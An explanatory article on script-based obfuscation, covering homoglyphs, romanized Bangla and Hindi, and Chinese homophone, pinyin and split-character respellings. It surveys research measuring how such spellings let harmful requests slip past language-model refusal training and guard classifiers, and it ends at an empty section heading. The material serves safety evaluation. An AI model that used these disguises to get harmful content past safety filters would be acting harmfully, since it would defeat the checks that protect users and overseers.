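# Script-based obfuscation of text and the safety training of language models

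## Scripts, tokens and the two safety layers

Script-based obfuscation means rewriting text in different characters so that people can still read the words but software may not recognise them. A writer might swap a letter for a digit of similar shape, replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, choose a Chinese character that sounds like the intended one, or spell Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Some people do this to get past a filter, but many others normally type this way.

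Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline harmful requests, and often put a separate filter in front of them. Researchers have built and tested both safeguards mostly on text in standard spelling, so a harmful request in an unusual spelling may get through, and the filter may block a harmless one. How often either happens depends partly on what a computer receives when a person types a word, which differs from what the person sees.

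### Characters and scripts

A script is a set of letters and other signs, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic or Chinese characters. Scripts and languages do not match one to one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) gives Japanese, which uses four scripts, as the best-known mixture, and Turkish as a language that moved from Arabic letters to Latin ones. A language's native script is the one in which a country officially writes it. Many languages are also written daily in romanized form, meaning in Latin letters chosen by sound, or in a mixture of scripts.

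Unicode, the worldwide standard for storing characters as numbers on computers, gives each character its own number, or code point, which programmers write as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, brought the total to 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026) page.

Unicode assigns code points to characters, and the font determines their shape on the screen. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, treats letters of different scripts as distinct characters even when they look or sound the same. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the capital A, which is U+0041 in Latin, U+0391 in Greek and U+0410 in Cyrillic. On most screens, readers can't tell the three apart. Such overlaps are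 common because scripts share ancestors and borrow from one another, and because simple shapes such as a line or circle are easy to invent independently. Separate code points have practical uses, such as letting software sort Russian words in Russian order without mixing in Latin letters.

### From characters to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and the language model receives a sequence of token numbers rather than the code points. Most current tokenizers use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from the bytes in which a computer stores text. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, three. During its own training, the tokenizer finds the pair of neighbouring bytes that occurs most often in a large body of text and merges it into a new unit. It repeats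 this, counting the new unit as well, until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare strings remain split into several.

A tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent text in any script, but *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) points out that the method does not guarantee that it will do so efficiently. If the tokenizer saw too little Hindi to learn the merges, each Devanagari character takes three tokens, which *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) calls the byte-fallback regime.

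GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). If the Latin "a" is replaced with the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), the word looks the same to a reader, but the letter is stored as two bytes (D0 B0 in hexadecimal) instead of one (61). The token "aw" stands for the bytes 61 77, and that sequence no longer occurs in the word, so the tokenizer has to use other tokens for the middle. The model receives a different series of numbers, and nothing in it marks the series as another way to write "strawberry".

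Models handle much of this variation. Putting a space before "strawberry" changes the tokens to "stra" and "wberry", and Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across a short list of variants with capitals, spaces and punctuation. A model has to learn from examples that all these variants are the same word. Its training data contains many examples with a capital letter or a leading space but few with a stray Cyrillic letter, and the number in romanized Bengali depends on what its developers collected.

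An unusual written form does not always need more tokens. Researchers have compared token counts for the same text in native script and in Latin letters, and the result depends on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) used 10,000 Wikipedia strings, romanized by native speakers, in each of 12 South Asian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used a fixed conversion scheme for eight Indian languages, and *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) converted 2.8 million Ukrainian word forms.

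| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens in Latin letters, as a multiple of native script | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 South Asian languages | cl100k_base, used by GPT-4 | 0.25 to 0.53 | *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* |
| Nine languages of India | Sarvam-1, built for Indian languages | 1.55 to 1.86 | *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* |
| Tamil | Tokenizer of an Indian-language reasoning model | 2.58 | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* |
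| Ukrainian | Llama 4 | 1.10 to 1.19 | *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* |

Across five languages, *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* found that the tokenizer favours whichever script dominates the web for that language. In *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), however, sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters were within one or two tokens of each other on average. Real ciphers have a more predictable effect. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) shifted every letter of a 613-character English passage three places along the alphabet, which raised its token count from 128 to 294. A high token count can therefore indicate text that is rare in the tokenizer's training data, whether that text is a cipher or some people's ordinary language.

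### Refusal training and guard models

Developers rely on two safeguards against harmful requests. One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline them. The same model interprets the prompt and determines whether to answer, so it has to detect the harm while processing the text. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) builds on earlier findings that refusal depends on a particular direction in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading. In this account, the model refuses once activity along that direction passes a threshold, so a harmful request can get through if the model doesn't represent it as harmful or represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. The three models tested were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, but it is hard to see how any model could refuse a request because of harm it hadn't detected in some form.

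The second safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels the prompt, and in some set-ups the answer too, as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. A guard model is usually much smaller than the model it protects and has its own training data and often its own tokenizer.

The guard and the model's refusal training are separate, so either can fail without the other. Zychlinski and Kainan describe the dangerous combination, in which the model can interpret an encoded text but the guard cannot. The guard then passes the prompt, and only refusal training can prevent a harmful answer. In the opposite case, the guard flags a harmless message in an unfamiliar spelling, and the user gets no answer even if the model would have answered well.

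*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) measured both layers in a paired test of 2,049 Bangla prompts. Identical items were written in native script, in Latin letters, and in a mixture with words from other languages, so that only the written form varied. In native script and with no guard, six language models complied on average with 35.8% of the harmful prompts. Putting the guard PolyGuard in front of them lowered this to 19.6%, so the guard stopped many requests that the models would have answered, but others passed both layers.

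### What counts as script-based obfuscation

Text counts as script-based obfuscation here if it meets two conditions. First, the intended reader can recover the original words by reading, without a key or program. Second, the disguise relies on a property of a writing system: two characters share a sound or shape, one character contains smaller ones, or the letters of one script can spell a language that normally uses another. "Str4wb3rry" meets both conditions because 4 resembles an A and 3 a reversed E. Romanized Bangla also meets both, provided the intended reader knows Bangla.

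Translation is not script-based obfuscation. Someone who knows French and reads "fraise" recovers the meaning, strawberry, but not the English word, and the spelling disguises nothing. The distinction affects how to read published figures. Ifebi and colleagues used a translation program to turn English prompts into another language and then changed the script, so a comparison with the English original mixes the effects of the two steps. To isolate the effect of the script, one has to compare the romanized Korean prompt with the same prompt in Korean script.

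Code-switching, the mixing of languages within a sentence, is outside the subject for a similar reason. "I bought fraises at the market" changes the vocabulary but keeps every word in its standard spelling. People who mix languages often romanize as well, and the romanized words do belong to the subject. Kabir and colleagues produced a controlled version of this mixing with a program that replaced about 40% of the words in their prompts with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

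Ciphers are a more instructive test. Base64, a standard way of packing data into 64 plain characters, turns "strawberry" into "c3RyYXdiZXJyeQ==". It fails both conditions because it operates on bytes rather than letters and almost nobody can read the output. Shifting each letter three places gives "vwudzehuub". This uses a property of a writing system, the order of the alphabet, and fails only because a reader cannot recover the word on sight. Zychlinski and Kainan group leetspeak, which replaces letters with look-alike digits, with Base64, reversed text and letter-shifting. The grouping suits their aim of spotting text that breaks into odd tokens, but a result for the whole group is weak evidence about spellings that people can read.

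A typing error such as "strawbrery" is readable and changes the tokens, but it is an accident and doesn't exploit any feature of the script. Slang usually replaces one word with another, and the letters in "dough" don't help a reader who has never heard it used for money. Some informal spellings are closer to script-based obfuscation. "U" for "you" works because the name of the letter sounds like the word, which is the principle behind many Chinese substitutions, so it meets both conditions even though people who text it aren't hiding anything.

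Attacks that use invisible characters fall just outside script-based obfuscation because they leave the visible words intact and exploit the encoding itself. Unicode 18.0 added advice on making certain misused invisible characters visible, and the Unicode Consortium gave attacks on AI applications as a reason.

### The same forms in ordinary writing

The two conditions for obfuscation describe only the text and its effect, not the writer's motive, and most of the forms that meet them are also everyday writing. Roughly 250 million people speak Bangla, and Kabir and colleagues note that users write it online in native script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, distinguish six forms in regular use, including regional dialect and "noisy" spelling. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) treats the English spellings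 "u" and "doin" as normal variation, and notes that a tokenizer may keep "doing" whole while splitting "doin" into "do" and "in". Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, points out that even look-alike letters can appear innocently, in text that someone copied from a web page.

The script a message is written in is not evidence of intent. If one romanized message in a thousand were harmful, a filter that blocked all romanized text would stop 999 harmless messages from people typing as usual for each harmful one. More selective filters have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hassan and Hossain's guard catches 88.5% of unsafe Bangla prompts, but its main weakness is that it also blocks harmless prompts in dialect or noisy spelling.

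### Counting failures

Three rates recur in this research:

- The miss rate is the number of harmful texts that a classifier passes as safe, divided by all harmful texts.
- The false alarm rate is the number of harmless texts that it flags, divided by all harmless texts.
- The attack success rate is the number of harmful prompts that count as answered, divided by all harmful prompts in the test.

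In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a guard passes 30 of the harmful ones and flags 5 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 30% and its false alarm rate is 5%. The 30 missed prompts reach the model, which refuses 10, gives real help on 12, and misreads the other 8 and answers a different question. If an attack succeeds only when the model helps, the success rate across the 100 harmful prompts is 12%. If any response other than a refusal counts as success, the 8 misreadings raise the rate to 20%. A researcher who tested the model alone on just those 30 prompts would report 40% or 67% for the same behaviour.

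The 8 misreadings matter a lot here because unusual spelling makes models misread. Ifebi and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever their automated judge does not class the response as a refusal. They first discard incoherent output, such as answers under 20 characters or in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer to the wrong question passes this filter and counts as a success. Maddula sorts responses into four groups: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and indeterminate. Safe responses include polite redirections as well as refusals. Comprehension failures include a case in which Mistral 7B's response to a Base64 request for help with a database attack contained a claim to have decoded the text and a recipe for tomato sauce.

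Maddula put 300 harmful requests to five small models in plain English and in six altered forms. In plain English, the models gave harmful help 22.87% of the time and almost never misread the request. In leetspeak with added emoji, harmful help fell to 2.40% and misreadings rose to 36.47%. If only harmful help is counted, leetspeak appears to make the models nearly ten times safer. A judge that looks only for refusals might count the misreadings as harmful too, and the rate would then rise from about 23% in plain English to about 39% in leetspeak, making leetspeak look like a dangerous weakness. Of the 343 answers that were harmful in plain English, 242 became misreadings in leetspeak and only 67 became safe responses. The exact shares are uncertain because one model, Mistral 7B, produced most of the harmful answers, and the automated judge labelled responses as misreadings more readily than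 the human checker did.

Command A+, a larger model from Cohere, showed a similar pattern in the Bangla tests. When Kabir and colleagues romanized the harmful prompts, its compliance dropped from 32.0% to 17.8%. The researchers think this happened because the model could not follow the text, and that is probably a better explanation than greater caution. When the same model acted as a classifier, romanization raised the share of unsafe prompts it labelled safe from 49.2% to 87.8%, whereas a more cautious model would not have labelled so many safe. Its rate of suitable answers to prompts that were rude but deserved a reply also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2%. Compliance is also hard to judge. The two automated judges agreed on it for only 48.2% of responses, and a third model had to settle the rest.

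Guard models can also appear to improve when they have not. Llama Guard 3 missed 57.3% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 51.8% of the romanized ones, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, so it was flagging more harmless prompts as well as more unsafe ones. This can be seen only by testing harmless prompts, which are also useful for evaluating language models. If a model answers harmless questions correctly in a given written form, it can read that form, and a low rate of harmful help is then much better evidence that refusal training is working. Maddula included no harmless prompts and acknowledges that the results cannot separate general trouble with altered text from an effect specific to harmful requests.

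## Chinese characters replaced by sound or by shape

A Chinese speaker who wants to disguise 苹果 (píngguǒ, "apple") can write 平果, 蘋果, "ping guo" or "pg", and other Chinese speakers can usually recover the word. English has far fewer readable respellings of "apple". The code points of 苹 (U+82F9) and 平 (U+5E73) don't show that the two characters sound alike.

A Chinese character has many possible replacements because Mandarin has few distinct syllables, each shared by many characters, and because most characters consist of smaller parts that also appear in others.

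### Few syllables, many characters

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and most words have one to four characters. Pinyin, the official way to spell Mandarin in Latin letters, marks the tone of each syllable with an accent, as in "píng". Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) collected 11.7 million posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, for *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*. The posts contained 12,166 different characters but only 419 different syllables, ignoring tone. On average, each syllable has at least 37 characters, counting the 3,365 characters with two or more readings under each of their syllables.

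Many of these characters are rare, and they are spread unevenly across syllables. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 80% of syllables have more than one character, and half of those have five or more. A substitute with the wrong tone can still be understood, since native speakers often notice the error and correct it from context.

Replacements can also make use of a character's parts. 树 (shù, "tree") consists of 木, 又 and 寸 from left to right. Most Chinese characters combine a part that hints at the meaning with a part that gives the sound. In 苹 (píng), these are 艹, the sign for plants, and 平 (píng, "flat") below it. Dropping the plant sign leaves 平, which has the same sound and a similar shape. The sound part is not always a good guide to pronunciation, though. Dropping the water sign from 池 (chí, "pond") leaves 也 (yě, "also"), which looks similar but sounds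 quite different.

### Respelling by sound

Homophone substitution replaces characters with others that sound the same or nearly the same. The new characters may form a real word, as when people write 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish") as 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken"), or they may make no sense together. In both cases, readers recover the intended word by silently sounding out the text and ignoring what the characters mean.

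*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that restores disguised insults. It links two characters by sound if any of their readings match, ignoring tone. It also treats five pairs of sounds as equal because speakers in some regions mix them up: n and l, zh and z, ch and c, sh and s, and final "ng" and "n". Under this rule 山 (shān, "mountain") matches 三 (sān, "three"), 男 (nán, "male") matches 蓝 (lán, "blue"), and 苹 matches characters read "pin" as well as those read "ping". A character with two readings can match on either one. For example, 乐 is read lè ("happy") or yuè ("music"), so it also matches 月 (yuè, "moon").

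A rule this broad also matches ordinary words. 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches the slang word 杠精 (gàngjīng, someone who argues for the sake of arguing) because the rule ignores tone and treats "gan" as "gang". Some substitutions have also become established words. Ma and colleagues observe that 辣鸡 is now more frequent on social media than the word it replaced. Someone who has seen it hundreds of times understands it without working out the original word, and a language model may likewise have learned it from training data.

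Writing the whole word in pinyin, as "ping guo", keeps every syllable and loses only the tones and the choice of characters. Different words can then look the same. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "da ren", which can be 大人 ("grown-up") or 打人 ("to hit someone"). If the writer also omits the spaces, the boundaries between syllables can disappear, so "xian" might be 先 ("first") or the city of Xi'an.

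Pinyin is also how most people in mainland China type. They enter the letters and pick the characters from a list, so a wrong pick produces a homophone by accident. A message containing 平果 may have a typing error, or it may be about Pingguo, a city in southern China whose name is written with these characters.

Pinyin initials keep only the first letter of each syllable, so they lose much more information than full pinyin. The letters "sr" can stand for 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday"), 收入 (shōurù, "income"), 诗人 (shīrén, "poet"), 输入 (shūrù, "input") or 私人 (sīrén, "private"), and Yang and colleagues point out that a phrase for killing someone has the same initials. Pinyin syllables begin with 23 different letters, which gives 529 possible pairs of initials. The 419 syllables give 175,561 two-syllable combinations, so each pair of initials covers about 330 of them on average. Most of these combinations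 are not words, but many are.

Readers need the surrounding sentence to understand "sr". In 祝你sr快乐 ("happy sr to you"), only "birthday" fits. Many Chinese internet users abbreviate common words this way to save time, and their readers know the usual abbreviations by heart.

### Respelling by shape

Replacing a character with one of similar shape works best when the reader barely looks at individual characters. Yang and colleagues use the sentence 也塘里的水很清 ("the water in the pond is clear"), in which 也 ("also") replaces 池 ("pond"). The reader fills in 池 because it so often occurs with the next character, 塘, which also means "pond". Simple characters without a removable part can have look-alikes too, such as 比 ("compare") and 此 ("this").

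Character splitting writes the parts of one character as separate characters, so 树 becomes 木又寸. Parts that were already side by side are easier to read after splitting because Chinese text usually runs from left to right, so they stay in order. Splitting 苹 gives 艹平, which is harder to read because the parts were stacked vertically. Splitting also loses the original pronunciation, since 木又寸 reads "mù yòu cùn" rather than "shù". Comparing sounds therefore doesn't help a filter recognize the original character, and a filter that compares text character by character has to match three characters to one.

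Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional characters, while mainland China uses Simplified ones, which often have fewer strokes. "Apple" is 蘋果 in Traditional and 苹果 in Simplified. Both forms have the same sound and meaning, and many readers know both. Software can mostly convert Traditional to Simplified with a table, but the reverse is harder because Simplified Chinese merged some characters. For example, 发 corresponds to 發 in "send out" and to 髮 in "hair". Millions of people ordinarily write entirely in Traditional characters, but a single Traditional character in a Simplified sentence is unusual. It may only mean that someone copied a name.

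Yang and colleagues asked four educated native speakers to rate how readable each kind of respelling was, from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). A program had altered about 28% of the characters in each sentence. The table lists the average scores with harmless examples.

| Method | Example | Still available to the reader | Lost | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional form | 苹果 → 蘋果 | Sound and meaning | Simplified shape | 4.5 |
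| Full pinyin | 苹果 → ping guo | Syllables | Tone, choice of characters | 4.4 |
| Homophone | 苹果 → 平果 | Syllables, sometimes tone | Choice of characters | 4.2 |
| Similar character | 池塘 → 也塘 | Rough shape | Usually sound and meaning | 3.7 |
| Pinyin initials | 苹果 → pg | First letter of each syllable | Everything else about the sound | 3.5 |
| Split character | 树 → 木又寸 | The parts | Sound, boundary between characters | 3.5 |

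The order fits what each method removes, but the scores are probably too high. The researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3, so the least readable ones don't count towards the averages. Their sentences were also insulting comments from social media, where the tone of the remaining text makes a missing insult easy to guess. (Their list has two more methods, shuffling characters and replacing words with emoji, which mostly reorder or replace words instead of respelling them.)

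Respelling is one of several ways people disguise Chinese text. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, classified 480 Chinese test prompts about self-harm and violence by their main disguise. Pinyin accounted for 34, and misspellings, homophones and similar characters together for 20. A hedging tone, such as presenting the request as curiosity or research, accounted for 103. These figures are weak evidence of how often people use each method online, because one native speaker wrote all the prompts, drawing on patterns seen in Chinese online communities.

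### How the spellings multiply

A writer can choose the character for each syllable separately. If a word has n syllables and each can be written with k characters, the word has up to kⁿ spellings, including the correct one.

With six common characters read "ping" (苹, 平, 评, 瓶, 屏, 凭) and six read "guo" (果, 国, 过, 锅, 郭, 裹), a writer can spell "apple" in 36 ways, including 平果 and 瓶国, literally "bottle country". If each syllable can also appear in full pinyin or as an initial, it has eight options and the word has 64 spellings, including mixtures such as "平guo" and "p果". At the Weibo average of 29 characters per syllable, a two-syllable word has 841 spellings, a three-syllable word 24,389 and a four-syllable word 707,281. Most of these use obscure characters that would puzzle readers, so the number of practical spellings is far smaller, though still too large to list by hand.

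Software can avoid the list by converting the text to toneless pinyin and searching for "ping guo". One entry then covers all 841 spellings, but it also matches unrelated text. 评过 (píngguò) means "have rated", and 平果 is a city. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a match can also span two words. The sentence 他的水平果然很高 means "his level really is high", and it contains 平果 where 水平 ("level") is followed by 果然 ("really"). A program that corrected this to 苹果 would misspell 水平 as 水苹.

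Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated how many such matches a censor would face. They took 422 keywords that Weibo appeared to censor, generated up to 20 homophones for each from common characters, and searched their uncensored posts for them, finding an average of 5,510 innocent matches per keyword. At Weibo's volume at the time, roughly 100 million posts a day, that is about 47,000 matches per keyword each day. A moderator reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours a day to check them. For all 422 keywords together, the researchers estimated nearly 20 million posts, or about 20% of the daily total. This estimate counts a post once for each keyword it matches, so it is too high if some posts match several, but even a much smaller share would be a lot of innocent conversation to block.

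Long words have the most possible spellings, but a random string of four or five characters almost never occurs in ordinary text. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues noted that a censor could therefore ban every homophone of a long keyword with little effect on other users, so they shortened long keywords to two or three characters. Short words are harder to filter, and single characters are the hardest, because every character with the same sound is a possible match.

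### Joining the parts again

Splitting looks easier to reverse than homophone substitution, since 木又寸 can hardly be anything but 树, but joining parts wherever they appear would damage ordinary text. A program that did this from a table of characters and their parts would turn 女子篮球 ("women's basketball") into 好篮球 ("good basketball"), because 好 (hǎo, "good") is made up of 女 ("woman") and 子 ("child"), and 女子 is also an ordinary word for "woman". It would also change 人人 ("everyone") to 从 ("from"), which is made up of two 人 side by side.

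A program could instead join parts only if they don't already form a word. It would restore 木又寸 and leave women's basketball alone, but it would also leave 今天天气很女子 (literally "the weather today is very woman") unchanged, though a human reader sees that the writer means "very good". So the program has to take the whole sentence into account, as several of the tools that restore original spellings do, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

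Korean has a similar problem, but Unicode provides part of the solution. Korean letters are written in square blocks, one for each syllable. The block 봄 ("spring") consists of ㅂ, ㅗ and ㅁ, and someone can disguise it by typing the three letters in a row. Unicode has a code point for each complete block and two further sets of code points for the letters. The set of joining letters has separate code points for a consonant at the start of a syllable and the same consonant at the end. A Korean keyboard normally produces letters from the other set, the standalone letters, when someone types a letter by itself. In that set, most consonants have the same code point for both positions.

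Normalization, the conversion of variant characters to one standard form, comes in several versions. The version called NFC assembles joining letters into blocks but leaves standalone letters as they are. NFKC first converts standalone letters to joining ones and then assembles them. The conversion turns an ordinary consonant such as ㅁ into the kind that starts a syllable, even if the writer meant it to end one. Applying Unicode's rules to a few harmless strings gives these results:

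| Input | Intended text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining letters U+1107, U+1169, U+11B7 | 봄 ("spring") | 봄 | 봄 |
| Standalone ㅂㅗㅁ | 봄 ("spring") | Unchanged | 보 and a loose ㅁ |
| Standalone ㅅㅏㄱㅘ | 사과 ("apple") | Unchanged | 사과 |
| Standalone ㄷㅏㄺ | 닭 ("chicken") | Unchanged | 닭 |
| Standalone ㅋㅋㅠㅠ | Laughter, then tears | Unchanged | A loose ㅋ, the block 큐, a loose ㅠ |

"Apple" is restored because neither of its syllables ends in a consonant. "Spring" is not, because its last letter is treated as the start of another syllable, which doesn't exist. "Chicken" ends in consonants too, but the combination ㄺ occurs only at the end of a syllable, so Unicode correctly converts it to a syllable-final letter.

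The last row is the Korean counterpart of the women's basketball example. Koreans type ㅋㅋ for laughter and ㅠㅠ for crying eyes, often together. NFKC joins the middle letters into 큐, a syllable the writer didn't intend. NFC avoids this mistake, but it doesn't join any letters typed on an ordinary keyboard. Neither joins Chinese parts, because Unicode doesn't treat 女子 and 好 as two forms of the same text.

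### From puns to campaigns against them

Chinese speakers made puns on sound long before anyone filtered their messages. Language Log's *Punning banned in China* describes families who kept a saddle (鞍, ān) in the main hall because the word sounds like "peace" (安, ān). Bats appeared in decorations because the second syllable of their name, 蝙蝠 (biānfú), sounds like "fortune" (福, fú).

Online censorship gave these puns another purpose. The best-known example plays on 和谐 (héxié, "to harmonize"), which became slang for censoring. Weibo users wrote about river crabs (河蟹, héxiè) instead, a word whose pronunciation differs only in the tone of its second syllable. Such puns worked because platforms relied partly on keyword matching. King and colleagues, whose research Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues draw on, founded a social media company in China to learn how censorship worked there, and found that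 it combined automated keyword review with large numbers of human censors.

A popular pun such as "river crab" doesn't work for long, because a censor can ban it, even if that also blocks some posts about seafood. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues therefore had a program choose a homophone at random each time, so that no single replacement became common enough to ban. They tested it on 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored, reposting each one both in its original form and with the keywords replaced.

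Of the posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.9 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. The paper's claim that homophones made posts last three times longer comes from this comparison, which involves 177 altered posts and only 31 originals. Many more of the originals disappeared when Weibo shut the accounts that had posted them. After 48 hours, 239 of the 576 altered posts that had appeared were gone, as were 226 of the 552 originals, a difference too small to be meaningful. The substitution delayed censorship but did not prevent it. The accounts were also new and had no followers, and many of the topics were old, so Weibo may have watched them less closely than it would watch a popular user.

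To test whether people could read the altered posts, the same researchers showed them to 22 native speakers, who reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings (3%). But the participants named all the original keywords in only 30% of the readings, and at least half of them in 60%, even though they knew in advance that some words were homophones. Most of them probably got the general point of a post without recovering every word, which is a weaker kind of readability than the low difficulty rate suggests.

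Chinese authorities and platforms have tried several times to stop such spellings. After an early official ban on puns, the China scholar David Moser said in a comment quoted by Language Log that he suspected linguistic purity was an excuse to suppress jokes about the country's leaders. In July 2022, Weibo announced that it would act against homophones and "misspelled" words to stop harmful information. The announcement received more than 180 million views on the platform, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*.

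On October 11, 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a campaign with the Ministry of Education against irregular language online. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the announcement, which targets the distortion of "sound, form and meaning", along with slang and obscure expressions. That wording covers nearly every method in the table above. *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) reports that the campaign concentrated on prominent places such as trending lists and home pages, and that the regulator justified it as necessary to protect minors.

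Critics saw the campaign mainly as censorship. PEN International's *China* (2024) called on the government to respect freedom of expression. China Digital Times reported that many Chinese users blamed the censors and the platforms. They are partly right, since people who expect a filter to delete an ordinary word have a reason to misspell it. But censorship can't be the whole explanation, because abbreviations also save time and many puns are just jokes. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* cites experts who saw the campaign as an attempt to contain the slang and abbreviations of younger users.

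The official effort has continued in 2026 with a revised national language law, which took effect on January 1, according to the Ministry of Education notice *2026年国家通用语言文字推广普及宣传周海报发布* (教育部, 2026). *协同提升青少年数字语言文化素养* (姚 and 容, 2026), an article on teaching young people to write online, explains that the law makes the standard language the basis for online programmes and games.

In June the internet regulator began a three-month campaign against misleading or abusive account names. Its notice, 中央网信办's *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知* (2026), lists homophones, obscure words and emoji among the ways users mock or insult others in their names, pictures and profiles. The campaign is narrower than the 2024 one because it concerns homophones used for abuse rather than irregular spelling in general.

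In the most recent case, 环球网's *抖音公告：下架、禁言、封禁* (2026) reports that Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, announced measures on September 22, 2026, against users who used code words and homophones to direct customers to illegal or prohibited sales elsewhere. Within about a month, Douyin had penalised 5,368 accounts for promoting tobacco and acted on 28,000 comments advertising medicines. It didn't say how many of these accounts and comments used homophones, so the figures are a better guide to the size of the trade than to how common homophones are. Douyin said it detects violations through automated recognition, human review and user reports.

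## How well models recognise disguised Chinese text

Native speakers can read most respelled Chinese, and several research teams have tested whether language models can too. In most of these tests, a model labels a social media post as harmless or as toxic, meaning insulting, threatening or discriminatory. Guard models and content moderators do this kind of labelling. Far fewer studies have measured whether models refuse harmful requests written in disguised Chinese.

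### An early test with homophones

For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 2,293 offensive and 2,289 harmless posts from an older dataset and used a program to replace about 30% of the characters in each post with homophones. They scored each system by macro F1. For the offensive label, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of posts labelled offensive that are offensive and R is the share of offensive posts that are labelled offensive. F1 for the harmless label is calculated the same way. Macro F1 is the average of the two, and a perfect system scores 1.

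A list of offensive words scored 0.300 on the original posts and 0.003 on the respelled ones, because the respelling had removed the listed words. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, fell only from 0.796 to 0.727. It could evidently read many of the homophones or guess the tone from the rest of the post.

Models may label some disguised posts correctly by guessing. When Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its labels, it sometimes correctly flagged a post as offensive but gave an explanation that didn't match the hidden words. Such answers count as correct when only the labels are scored.

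### Eight changes compared

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing models on the respelled sentences they had asked people to rate for readability. Their dataset, CNTP, starts from 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, picked out the toxic words, and human checkers judged its selection correct 98.6% of the time. A program then altered those words in eight ways, producing 20,087 disguised sentences.

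Nine models labelled the sentences. The table gives each model's detection rate, the percentage of toxic sentences it flagged (100 minus the miss rate). Four columns give results for instructions in Chinese, and the last gives results for instructions in English.

| Written form | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-4-Air | Qwen-turbo | GPT-4o, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 77 |
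| Traditional characters | 94 | 82 | 93 | 95 | 75 |
| Full pinyin | 89 | 74 | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| Shuffled characters | 79 | 64 | 83 | 90 | 47 |
| Split characters | 74 | 56 | 73 | 83 | 40 |
| Emoji | 73 | 59 | 77 | 90 | 46 |
| Similar characters | 67 | 60 | 70 | 86 | 38 |
| Pinyin initials | 56 | 42 | 55 | 79 | 26 |
| Homophones | 49 | 39 | 53 | 68 | 21 |

Homophones and initials reduced recognition the most in all four models. Models from Chinese developers had no clear advantage, even though they are presumably trained on more Chinese text. With Chinese instructions, two of them, Qwen-turbo (86%) and DeepSeek-V3 (60%), had the highest and lowest averages of the nine models across the eight changes.

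Human readers found homophones easier to read than split characters, but GPT-4o detected far more of the split characters. This may be because 木又寸 looks odd and still contains the parts of 树 ("tree"), whereas 平果 (for 苹果, "apple") is two ordinary characters with their own meanings. A text-only model has to learn from its training data which characters sound alike.

Traditional characters hardly reduced detection, as one would expect for a standard written form. But GPT-4o detected 94% of the sentences with Traditional characters and only 81% of the originals, and familiarity can't explain why a disguise would make an insult easier to detect. A Traditional word may stand out in a Simplified sentence and make the model more likely to flag the sentence. If so, it would also flag more harmless sentences containing a Traditional word. The benchmark doesn't test this, because the program respelled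 only the toxic sentences.

### The effect of the instructions

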